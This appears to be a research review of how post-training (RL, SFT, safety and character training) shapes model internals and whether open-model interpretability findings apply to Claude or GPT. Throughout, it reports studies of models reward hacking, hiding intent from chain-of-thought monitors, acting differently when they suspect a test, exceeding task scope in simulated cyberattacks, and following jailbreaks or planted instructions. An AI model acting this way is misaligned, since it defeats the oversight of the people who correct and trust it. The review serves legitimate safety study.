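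The SAE also failed to account for about half of the variation in the activations, so it could have missed new features. The team designed a synthetic test of whether RL can create new features, but they report no result from it.

How much RL adds beyond prompting seems to depend on how hard the problems are. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the original model scored 39.6 per cent. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised this to 74.8, close to the RL model's 76.0. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the score only from 36.0 to 45.2, while the RL model reached 61.4. Worked examples therefore matched nearly all of RL's gain on GSM8K but only about a third of it on MATH-500.

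### What changes in the weights

Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, compared how GRPO and SFT change a model's weights. They trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a fully open model, on 91,000 school-level maths questions, once with GRPO and once with SFT on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and saved 20 checkpoints from each run. SFT changed the weights more. It also quickly moved the model's output probabilities away from their starting values, while GRPO moved them slowly and left them much closer to those values.

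A likely reason is that SFT made the model imitate R1's writing, which was very different from its own, while GRPO only adjusted the probabilities of text the model had written itself. If so, the final merge in Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 may change a model similarly little, because the student also learns from its own text there. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Both methods made their biggest changes to the attention weights that determine which earlier words the model attends to, and smaller changes to the weights that determine what information it copies from those words. Rajani and colleagues suggest that training mainly teaches the model to attend to different words. But when they ran SFT on only the weights that determine which words the model attends to, it did worse on maths than before training, so the other changes must matter as well.

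Their GRPO run also achieved little, improving MATH-500 scores slightly and lowering GSM8K scores slightly. They first tried olympiad problems, but the model almost always failed them, so they switched to easier ones. OLMo-2 had already been through RL with verifiable rewards, so it may have had little left to gain. A run that barely improves a model will naturally seem to change little inside it, so this one provides little evidence about what happened inside R1, whose scores rose a great deal.

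Other evidence that post-training reuses existing mechanisms has a similar limitation, because most of it comes from studies of SFT or DPO. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists studies in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit, or in which DPO left an ability in place and bypassed it. The one study on the list that covers PPO and GRPO found stronger activations after those methods, spread across more of the model's internal connections, and weaker or inconsistent changes after DPO. Hu and colleagues also describe circuit analyses in which SFT and distillation created many new attention heads for reasoning, while GRPO activated far fewer.

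### How the amounts compare

A proper test of how the amount of RL affects a model's internals would involve training several copies of one model with, say, one, ten and a hundred units of RL, then examining each. The closest to this are Du and colleagues' continued run and an experiment in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026). Nagar and Tan trained three small models to play tic-tac-toe and examined one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, most closely, using SAEs at eight checkpoints over 2,240 updates.

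In the middle layers, the original model separated board positions mainly by whose turn it was. After RL, it separated them mainly by how far the game had gone. The measure for turns fell from 5,285 to 316, and the measure for progress rose from 274 to 2,330. Turn information became prominent again in the last layers, where the model needs it to choose a move. The signal for strategic ideas, such as blocking an opponent's win, stayed weak throughout. Nagar and Tan conclude that RL changed which of these concepts dominated without adding or removing information about them.

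The large shift in the middle layers is surprising because Du and colleagues studied the same model and found little change there. Nagar and Tan's method may have exaggerated the shift. They measured how cleanly groups of boards separated along the main axis of a t-SNE map, which compresses the activations for plotting, and the layout of such maps can change after small changes in the data. The difference in tasks may also explain the conflict, since tic-tac-toe is very different from school maths.

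If Nagar and Tan are right, a probe for whose turn it is would work on the model both before and after RL, but a list of the model's strongest features made before RL would not hold afterward. They also gave the models boards that can't occur in a real game. A probe could perfectly distinguish these from legal boards at every layer, yet the models played on them as if they were legal. Information that a researcher can read from the activations may therefore not affect what the model does.

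All of these runs are small by current standards. The table uses the estimates given earlier for R1-Zero and the figures Reflection reported for Beam.

| Training run | Largest model | Amount of RL |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | 47,000 problems with 8 attempts each, or 376,000 attempts |
| Du and colleagues | 7 billion (continued run: 1.5 billion) | 600 updates, then 2,000 more |
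| Rajani and colleagues | 7 billion | 91,000 questions |
| Nagar and Tan | 1.5 billion | 2,240 updates |
| R1-Zero | 671 billion | About 8,000 updates and 4 million attempts |
| Beam | 501 billion | More than 100 million attempts |

Shi and colleagues' models made about a tenth as many attempts as R1-Zero and less than 1/260 as many as Beam. If Rajani and colleagues had used R1-Zero's rate of 16 attempts per question, one pass through their questions would have taken about 1.5 million attempts. These ratios exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a small model may learn all it can from easy problems quickly. But they also don't account for the type of task. The controlled studies used short maths answers or a board game, while Beam's attempts were long sessions of writing and running code.

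The evidence that RL mostly strengthens existing features is fairly good for small models and short runs, so a feature found in an open model's base version will probably survive moderate RL. It is weak evidence about frontier runs, and signs that reasoning improves later than formatting are a reason not to extrapolate to them. Reflection could help by publishing checkpoints from Beam's agent training.

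### Which models researchers open

The same problem affects research on finished reasoning models. Hu and colleagues cite four studies for the finding that reasoning behaviours appear as directions researchers can steer. Three of the studies (Baek and Tegmark; Galichin and colleagues; Venhoff and colleagues) examined small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Only Hazra and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used the full R1. Four studies are too few to estimate what share of the field's work relies on distilled models, but they include some of the best-known work on the subject.

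The distilled models had only SFT, which added many specialised features and removed others in Shi and colleagues' experiments. R1 also went through a large round of SFT, so it probably shares some, but not necessarily all, of the features that SFT gave the distilled models. Rajani and colleagues note that DeepSeek's distilled models lost less general ability than their own SFT models, perhaps because 200,000 of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples weren't reasoning problems.

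Ward and colleagues found that a direction linked to backtracking (abandoning a line of reasoning and trying another) already exists in a base model, which suggests that post-training reuses what the base model has learned. Their reasoning model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from R1, so the result shows that SFT on R1's text can reuse such a direction. It doesn't show whether RL did the same in R1.

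Shi and colleagues avoided ready-made distilled models for this reason and trained their own. This gave them a clean comparison, but with much less RL. Researchers who want to study the effects of a large amount of RL have to look inside the large models, which is difficult because those models need so much memory.

Kimi K3's published weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common chip in university clusters, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least 20 of them. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so a team would need three servers, or 24 chips. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own similar chips, renting them would cost $48 an hour, or about $8,000 a week. This covers only running the model and assumes the team can find three connected servers to rent. R1 is easier to run because its 671 billion parameters fit on one server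 of eight newer H200 chips.

Training interpretability tools on R1 would also generate a lot of data. Shi and colleagues trained each crosscoder on 400 million tokens. R1 produces 7,168 numbers per token at each layer, so the same number of tokens would generate about 5.7 terabytes of activations for one layer at two bytes per number. Comparing R1 with its base model would double that.

Retraining K3 is further out of reach. Moonshot's file stores the model at about four and a half bits per parameter, a compressed format meant for running it. In the 16-bit format common in training, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 5.6 terabytes, before counting the extra memory that training needs. A university group with a grant could afford to study K3's internals for a few weeks, but it couldn't repeat Moonshot's RL, even at a tenth of the length, to see which features disappeared.

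## Reward models, safety data and character training

A university group that can't repeat Moonshot's RL could still repeat some of the smaller stages, such as SFT on refusals or preference training for a particular manner. These stages act most directly on the behaviours that safety researchers study in open models and then hope to find in Claude or GPT, such as refusing requests, flattering users or concealing an intention. This section starts with reward models because they can also change the reasoning text that researchers read to find out what a model is doing.

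### Which scorers read the reasoning

Developers who use a reward model or an AI judge to score a reasoning model's attempts have to decide whether to give it only the final answer or the chain of thought as well. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek gave the reward model for helpfulness only the answers, but gave the one for harmlessness the reasoning too.

For its 2025 model M1, MiniMax started with verifiable rewards, then gradually mixed in general tasks scored by reward models and trained the model's reasoning heavily against those scores. The reward models favoured long responses, so M1 learned to write longer ones. MiniMax had to repeatedly detect this during the run and recalibrate the reward models.

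Whether the reward model reads the reasoning or only the answers can change what a model learns. Suppose a user asks for help with something dangerous and the model makes four attempts. All four end in the same polite refusal, but in two of them the reasoning considers helping. If the reward model reads only the answers, it gives all four the same score, so every advantage under GRPO is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If it also reads the reasoning, it might score the attempts 1, 1, 0 and 0. The advantages are then +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the update makes the two chains of thought that openly consider helping less likely, although their answers were just as good.

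OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, sets out early guidelines on the evidence a developer should have before continuing a frontier RL run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because otherwise the model may learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines cover only RL, so they don't address what a developer may do to the reasoning during SFT.

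The closed companies haven't always kept to this rule. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes how OpenAI discovered that graders had been reading the reasoning in part of the RL for several recent models. This affected 1.5 per cent of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic made a similar mistake in about 8 per cent of the RL episodes for three Claude models. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that this error went unnoticed for a long time, and that a separate technical error had already exposed the reasoning in a smaller number of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training.

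| Model | Did a learned scorer read the reasoning during RL? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes for harmlessness, no for helpfulness |
| MiniMax-M1 | Yes, heavily, on general tasks |
| Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | By accident, in 1.5% of attempts |
| Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | By accident, in about 8% of episodes |

A researcher therefore can't assume that R1's reasoning came under this kind of pressure and Claude's didn't. DeepSeek hasn't said what share of R1's RL used the harmlessness reward model, so outsiders can't tell which model's reasoning came under more pressure.

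### What this could hide from a monitor or a probe

Safety researchers value reasoning text that no reward acts on directly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares it with activations, since both may contain things that training discourages a model from showing in its answers, such as an intent to misbehave. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o watch a more advanced model for reward hacking (getting the score without doing the task) in coding environments. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. According to a survey by Hu and colleagues, the same team also found that rewarding a model for clean reasoning can reduce hacking, but too much of this risks teaching the model to hide its intent.

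A probe can have the same problem. Training one to detect deception requires examples labelled as deceptive or honest, and the easiest source of labels is the model's own reasoning. If the model's training has removed the admissions from that reasoning, a researcher will label some deceptive examples as honest and the probe will learn her mistakes. She could avoid this by setting up situations in which she already knows the model is lying. The probe might then detect the intention to deceive in the activations even after it has disappeared from the text. It might also find nothing because training removed the intention itself, as the developer wanted.

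The best evidence on how much damage a small amount of this pressure does comes from OpenAI's investigation, which Redwood reviewed. OpenAI found that giving graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected parts of training. Redwood thought this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern it would otherwise have had.

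Redwood's remaining worry is about rare statements. If the model mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, that would be 0.1 per cent of 1.5 per cent, or 15 attempts in every million. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times as high, which looks like a mistake.) Over a long training run, the model could learn to stop mentioning such goals, and a general monitorability score might not change at all. Redwood put the chance that something like this happened at around 3 per cent.

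This is hard to rule out because frontier runs are so large. Redwood guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed the grader's score in 1 per cent of the affected attempts, it would have influenced training on up to 1.5 billion tokens, about a third as much text as DeepSeek's SFT set for R1. OpenAI also deliberately graded the reasoning in experiments, most of which had more affected samples than any released model. The properties it measured didn't change much, but Redwood notes that others, such as how often a model admits to bad intentions, might change at a different rate.

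In April 2025, Anthropic's researchers put hints in test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) gives the averages as 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for R1. R1's harmlessness scorer definitely read its reasoning, yet R1 was the more forthcoming model, which is some evidence against the idea that such scoring makes reasoning less forthcoming. But a harmlessness reward model wouldn't punish using a hint on a quiz, so the test may have missed the scoring's effect. The measure is also disputed. Exame reports later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava in which a hint shaped the written steps without being named, and in which other measures counted many of the supposedly unfaithful explanations as faithful.

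The gap between open and closed models may have another source. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* covers a test in which OpenAI told models to alter their reasoning in specified ways. For reasoning of around 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking did so 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 60.9 per cent. OpenAI had earlier reported that RL at the scale of the time did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully, but by November 2026 it was more worried. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that RL and training on model-generated data can both increase models' control over their reasoning, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

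If so, a model can become harder to monitor even when its developer never lets a grader see the reasoning. Open models are subject to the same influences, because their developers also use RL and a lot of text written by other models. But an interpretability team that finds R1's reasoning to be a fair guide to its activations has learned little about Astra, which has much better control over what it writes.

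Monitors are also less reliable than they were in Baker and colleagues' experiment. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra breaking rules. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI doesn't explain why in its documentation, or say how many records the comparison covered. AISI is concerned that models from the same family may share blind spots.

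### Training on written rules

Closed companies have published more about the rules they train on than about the training examples. OpenAI says in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that its models can reason about its safety policies when they answer a risky prompt, through a training method it calls deliberative alignment. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in 2024. The company first gives a model a safety policy and a prompt, and the model writes reasoning that applies the policy, then an answer. A judge keeps the good examples, and OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompt before using them for SFT, so the model has to learn to recall the rules itself. In the RL that follows, another judge scores the answers against the policy without seeing the reasoning.

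OpenAI heavily shapes its models' reasoning about safety through imitation, then stops scoring that reasoning. DeepSeek used imitation mainly to make R1's reasoning readable, and later trained that reasoning for safety with a reward. If the two approaches leave different traces, one would expect a GPT model to have some internal mechanism for recalling a policy partway through its reasoning. There is no obvious reason for R1 to have one.

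The constitution Anthropic released in January 2026 is much longer than the list of principles it published in 2022, and it explains the reasoning behind its rules. Anthropic says Claude uses it to generate several kinds of training data, including material about the constitution, conversations in which it is relevant, and rankings of possible responses. Outsiders can read the constitution but not the training examples, and they have no indication of how many there were.

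Open developers, by contrast, tend to name the training stage but not the rules behind it. DeepSeek and Moonshot both describe training for harmlessness, but neither has published anything like OpenAI's Model Spec. So a researcher who finds that K2 refuses one request and answers a similar one can't check whether Moonshot intended the difference.

Reflection's Beam shows how the new recipes affect safety training. It merges an alignment expert with an agentic one, both trained from the same checkpoint. Help Net Security reports that the company planned to publish safety results alongside the weights and to release the safety tests it had built. Outsiders could use those tests to measure how safely Beam behaves, but they would also need the alignment expert to measure how much safety behaviour the merge lost. NVIDIA's merges lost some of the teachers' skill, and there is no particular reason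 to expect refusals to transfer more completely than mathematical skill.

Separate training may also leave some unwanted habits uncorrected. Once Beam had web access, it began looking for other language models and querying them, although its developers hadn't trained it to. Habits like this probably come from agentic RL. An alignment model that didn't go through that RL wouldn't have them, so its training could correct them only if Reflection thought to include such cases.

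### What governments have measured

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three DeepSeek models. Under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), R1-0528, an update of R1, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

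With a gap this large, R1's safety training probably wasn't equivalent to that of the American models. CAISI's comparison group included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so the results are better explained by a difference between developers than by one between open and closed models. R1-0528 is also old by now, and its results are weak evidence about Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.

Closed models also differ from one another. AISI tested whether models would attack targets outside the scope of a simulated cybersecurity task. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on a software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to the Financial Express. Astra often noted the limits of its task in its reasoning and exceeded them anyway, but it did this far less when the testers stated the limits explicitly.

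None of these tests examined the models' internals. A model can comply with a malicious request because it fails to recognise the request as malicious, or because recognising it doesn't lead to a refusal. An interpretability researcher would study those two failures differently.

### Refusal inside reasoning models

The research that Hu and colleagues collect points mostly to the second failure. In and colleagues found that reasoning models already have enough safety knowledge but fail to activate it while they reason. Mao and colleagues concluded that the models' ability to refuse is damaged but not lost. Other teams found that the reasoning was unsafe more often than the final answers, and that unsafe reasoning was the main cause of unsafe answers. In one study, forcing models to reason more briefly made their answers less harmful.

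Yin and colleagues used probes to track the refusal signal token by token. In many poorly aligned reasoning models, the signal was strong while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. The team traced part of the drop to a small set of attention heads that weakened the signal.

This affects whether older findings on refusal apply to reasoning models. Researchers who study chat models without long reasoning usually measure a refusal direction at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens between the prompt and its answer. If Yin and colleagues are right, a measurement at the end of the prompt could find a strong refusal signal in a model that goes on to comply. A model trained with deliberative alignment could show a weak signal there and still refuse, because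 the signal might not strengthen until the model recalls the relevant policy. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this on a GPT model.

Most of these studies used open models, often ones distilled from R1. Hu and colleagues cite two teams that found distilled reasoning models refused harmful requests less often than the models they were made from. The original Llama and Qwen chat models had safety training, and SFT on reasoning text seems to have weakened its effect. The full R1 had harmlessness training at the end, so a weakness found in the distilled versions may not apply to it, let alone to Claude.

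The survey concludes more broadly that a model's internal signals are often more reliable than what it writes. Several of the underlying studies used probes or steering and found information in the activations that the reasoning text left out or contradicted. These findings are encouraging for interpretability as a method, but they give less reason to expect the same signals in the same places in a closed model, where the developer may have put different training pressure on the reasoning text.

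### Awareness of being tested

Some models now recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently as a result. OpenAI says this has already influenced alignment evaluation results, and cites work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3. In a November 2026 study, it counted how often six of its models wrote that they suspected a test. According to Exame, they did so in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one evaluation, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the episodes OpenAI examined from real use of Codex, its coding agent. The September guidelines advise developers to track models' awareness of evaluation and to set levels at which it blocks further training.

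These figures count only what the models wrote. A model may detect that it is being tested without mentioning it, so researchers look for signs of this in its activations. In the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that it had found internal representations related to test awareness, and that suppressing some of them made the model misbehave more often in some tests. The model's good behaviour in those tests therefore depended partly on these representations.

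Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable experiment on NVIDIA's open 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model. They trained it to add type hints (optional labels) to its Python code when it believed it was being evaluated. They then used steering to make it act as though it were in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained an obvious sign of a test. They had computed the steering direction from the model before this extra training, and it still worked afterwards.

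That is one of the more useful results on transfer, because it shows a direction surviving post-training that changed the behaviour it controls. However, the extra training was a modest amount of SFT-style work on a single model. The researchers had also put the behaviour there themselves, whereas Sonnet 4.5 acquired its awareness during ordinary training. Test awareness can be found and steered in both open and closed models, but these results don't show that it forms in the same way, or that an open model with less exposure to realistic test environments would develop it to the same degree.

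### Character

Anthropic first trained Claude's character in a separate stage, using Claude's rankings of its own answers, but its 2026 constitution covers honesty, care for users and Claude's view of itself in the same document as safety. Safety data and character training have therefore become hard to distinguish, so a researcher comparing Claude with an open model can't easily study one without the other.

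OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in the Model Spec, but it doesn't appear to have published a training procedure comparable to Anthropic's. Its most informative disclosure showed that a modest change to the mix of rewards had visibly changed an assistant's character. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. It explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had been holding the flattery in check.

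The open reproduction by Maiya, Lambert and colleagues used three small open-weight models and 11 personas, some pleasant and one malevolent. For each persona, the team wrote a short constitution and had a larger model answer prompts in character. The team then used DPO to move the small model toward those answers, and fine-tuned it with SFT on text in which it reflected on itself. These personalities held up better under adversarial prompts than ones created with a system prompt or by steering, and the models' scores on general benchmarks barely changed. A capability index therefore can't show whether two assistants have had similar character training.

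Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found directions, which they call persona vectors, inside two small open models for traits such as sycophancy. When they fine-tuned the models in various ways, the distance a model moved along a trait's direction correlated closely with how much of the trait appeared in its answers. Anyone with the weights of an open model and its base version could use this method to estimate how far post-training had pushed a trait, even if the developer had published nothing about it.

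Lu and colleagues (2026) found that personas inside three larger models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta, differ mainly along one axis, which is how far the persona is from the default helpful assistant. They found a similar axis in base models, which suggests that post-training positions the assistant within a space that pretraining has already built. Because the three developers use different recipes, the shared axis is good evidence that a feature this broad would also appear in Claude. It is much weaker evidence for anything specific, such as how Claude represents its own honesty or its reluctance to flatter.

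Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have published little about how they choose their models' personalities. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many examples it uses for character training, whether that training comes before or after the heavy RL, or how much the RL changes Claude's manner.

### Whether such small stages can matter

One could object that RL should determine what a model is like inside, because it is so much larger than safety and character training. Beam made more than 100 million attempts during RL, while a safety stage may use a few thousand examples. If the objection were right, a researcher could ignore the differences described above and compare only the RL.

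The clearest evidence against this comes from In et al., who found that reasoning models had safety knowledge they weren't using and trained them to use it, with 1,000 examples and 90 minutes on a single GPU. The models became much safer and kept their ability to reason. DeepSeek's SFT set for R1 had about 800 times as many examples. Similarly, Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after its DPO stage and stayed that way. Safety training may also change how a model writes its reasoning. Some recent OpenAI models repeat odd words in their chains of thought, and checkpoints saved before safety training reportedly do this much less, which surprised people who had attributed all of it to RL.

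But the amount of training pressure matters in some cases. The accidental grading at OpenAI applied little pressure and had no effect that the company could measure. The weaker refusals of the distilled reasoning models show that an ordinary capability stage can unintentionally undo earlier safety training.

These results fit together if small training stages mainly affect when a model uses something it already has. The models studied by In and colleagues already had the knowledge. A lot of unrelated training had stopped them from using it, and a little training was enough to bring it back into use. On that account, a refusal feature found in an open model probably has a counterpart in Claude, but when it becomes active depends on the safety training, including how late it came. The researcher would have good support for claiming that the feature exists, but weak support for claiming that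 it would stop Claude from answering a particular request.

A university group could test this for reward models by giving two copies of an open reasoning model the same harmlessness RL, but letting the reward model read the reasoning of only one copy. Probes and a crosscoder could then show whether the copies differ in their activations or only in what they write. However, the run would be short, and only OpenAI and Anthropic have checkpoints that would show whether the result holds over trillions of tokens of RL.

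## Whether models that behave alike work alike inside

Most researchers who study an open model in place of Claude or GPT assume that two models with the same behaviour produce it in similar ways. Outsiders can test part of that assumption without Anthropic's or OpenAI's checkpoints. Chlenski and colleagues changed the prompts given to eleven models, including GPT-4o, and compared how their answers changed. Szablewski and colleagues trained small models to behave alike and then examined their internals. In July 2026, Anthropic published a finding about Claude's internals, which other researchers have since looked for in Qwen.

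### Same answer, different reasons

Most of Chlenski's evidence comes from BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. The team turned each model's token probabilities into a single number, the log-odds:

log-odds = log P(true) − log P(false)

A model that gives "true" a probability of 88 per cent and "false" 12 per cent has log-odds of about 2. Negative log-odds mean the model gives "false" the higher probability. The team then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how far the log-odds moved, which they call the sentence's attribution.

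Suppose a passage about a museum contains the sentences "Entry costs nothing on Sundays" and "The city pays for all Sunday tickets". The question is whether the museum is free on Sundays, and two models both answer "true":

| Log-odds | Full passage | Without "Entry costs nothing on Sundays" | Without "The city pays for all Sunday tickets" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Model B | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

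The attributions for the sentences about entry and the city are 2.6 and 0.2 in Model A, and 0.1 and 2.5 in Model B. The models give the same answer with the same confidence, but A relies on the sentence about entry and B on the one about the city. A researcher who studied A's internals to see how it uses the sentence about entry would learn little about B.

Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation (r²) between two models' log-odds over all the questions. Attribution fidelity is the r² between their attributions over all 27,516 deletions. An r² of 1 means one model's numbers predict the other's perfectly after rescaling, and an r² of 0 means they have no value for predicting the other's this way.

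Across all 55 pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity was 0.72 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.45. Random variation between runs explains almost none of the shortfall in attribution, since even the noisiest pair could have reached 0.91. Some of the 0.45 arises because deleting the question weakens almost any model's answer. But the median was still 0.40 when only sentences from the passages were counted, against about 0.02 for shuffled data. So the models tended to rely on the same sentences, though the match was far from perfect.

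The gap between the two medians makes the models look more different in their reasons than they are. Any two competent models give positive log-odds when the correct answer is "true" and negative log-odds when it is "false". That alone produces a high correlation, even if the models have nothing else in common. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on questions with the same correct answer:

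| Questions included | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Both models right, answer "true" | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Both models right, answer "false" | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The models agree more on answers than on reasons, but most of this gap disappears once the correct answer is held fixed. The gap reverses when the comparison is also limited to questions both models get right, though leaving out wrong answers narrows the range of log-odds, which by itself lowers a correlation. Agreement on reasons stays at about the same moderate level throughout. Agreement on answers is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than it first appears.

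Closed models were no harder to match than open ones, with a median attribution fidelity of 0.40 for both open-to-open and open-to-closed pairs. However, the team counted three large Llama models as closed because it could reach them only through an online service, so only 15 of the 30 open-to-closed pairs involve GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Scores for the 30 pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.56, so the choice of open model matters a lot.

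The pair with the highest attribution fidelity, 0.83, was Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are generally thought to share their pretraining and differ in post-training. Alibaba pretrained the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 separately, probably with very similar recipes, and that pair reached 0.56. No open-weight model shares a base model with Claude, and these two pairs suggest, though they can't establish, that a shared base model does more than a shared recipe to make two models rely on the same evidence.

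Even models from the same company can react differently to the same change. In a separate test with 400 harder questions, the team replaced the system prompt (the standing instructions before a user's message). GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed closely on the answers, with a prediction fidelity of 0.84, but the new prompt shifted their answers on different questions, with an agreement below 0.1 between the shifts.

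### Similar attention, different effects

Interpretability researchers often look at how much a model attends to each earlier word. Chlenski and colleagues could measure this in five open models and found it very similar across them, with a median r² of 0.90. Even the smallest Qwen, whose answers agreed poorly with every other model's, attended to much the same words as the larger Qwen models.

Yet one model's attention was almost useless for predicting what would happen when the team deleted a sentence from another model's prompt (median r² of 0.002). This is partly because attention weights are never negative, while deleting a sentence can push an answer either way. When the team ignored the direction and measured only the size of the effect, average attention explained about 20 per cent of the variation, and about 14 per cent for sentences from the passages alone.

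The final-layer activations show where the models part. If deleting a sentence changes the final activation by Δz, and v is the direction that separates "true" from "false", then

attribution = Δz · v = |Δz| × |v| × cos(angle between Δz and v)

The models agreed well on the length of the change, |Δz|, with a median r² of 0.84, but poorly on its angle, with a median of 0.20. Much of the agreement on length comes from the system prompt, because deleting an instruction changes every model's activations a great deal. For passage sentences alone, the median r² was 0.60 for length and 0.14 for angle.

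A researcher who finds that an open model and another model attend to the same words has therefore learned little about whether those words affect both models the same way. Chlenski and colleagues suggest that training makes models agree along the directions that affect likely outputs and lets them differ elsewhere. They also say the pattern may come from post-training. In the Qwen base models, the log-odds stayed near zero whatever the correct answer was, and they separated by correct answer only in the instruction-tuned versions.

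### When an open model's explanation fits a closed one

On some questions, an open model can be a better guide to a closed one than their average agreement suggests. Chlenski and colleagues looked for such questions by comparing Qwen 2.5 14B with GPT-4o. They measured how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage, which they call support. On the third of questions with the most support, the sentence that most influenced Qwen's answer was also the most influential for GPT-4o 82 per cent of the time. Choosing a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o's 29 per cent of the time, and choosing the one that shared the most words with the question would have matched it 63 per cent of the time. On the remaining questions, Qwen's sentence matched GPT-4o's 47 per cent of the time.

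The same held for the five other models that the team accessed through online services, and when they used Llama 3.1 8B instead of Qwen. A researcher can compute support from the open model alone and use it to choose the questions on which the open model's explanation is most likely to carry over. The open model's confidence didn't work as a substitute for support, because a model can have high confidence in an answer that doesn't depend on any particular sentence.

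The method works worst in the cases where a safety researcher would need it most. It worked well when the open model answered "true", usually because one sentence stated the fact. It worked much less well when the answer was "false", because that answer often depends on something the passage leaves out. Qwen also couldn't be used to explain mistakes it didn't share. When a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, their top sentences matched in 40 to 49 per cent of the high-support questions, no better than on the low-support ones.

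The team examined the internals of five open models, all from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and none had reinforcement learning like R1's. The study therefore can't show whether heavy RL on both sides would make their reasons more similar. The closed models also change over time. Gemini gave identical outputs in five repeat runs, but these didn't fully match its outputs from about two months earlier.

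### The same habit after different training

Comparing finished models mixes up differences in training with differences in behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues removed most of the differences in behaviour. They gave small models one of three harmless habits: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes whenever food came up, or mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. They built 61 of these model organisms from two base models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and adjusted the training until models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Nearly all showed it at a rate within six percentage points of a reference model's. Outside the relevant topics, the habits appeared in 0.14 per cent of responses on average.

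The team trained the habit in seven ways. Six added it after normal post-training, using SFT on example conversations, SFT on invented documents that mention the habit, or DPO, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. For the seventh, the team reran OLMo's own DPO stage with part of its data changed, so the model learned the habit along with everything else in that stage. This is closer to how a habit might arise at a real developer.

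They also trained 96 models by distillation. Each student learned from text written by a teacher with a different base model. The teacher was either one of the first group of models or a model that was only prompted to show the habit.

The team then tried to discover each habit from the activations. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A second language model, which didn't know the habit, had to work out what it was from the oracle's answers. The table gives the average success rate:

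| How the model acquired its habit | Habit identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training with the habit worked into OLMo's DPO data | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on invented documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained with DPO | 5.6% |

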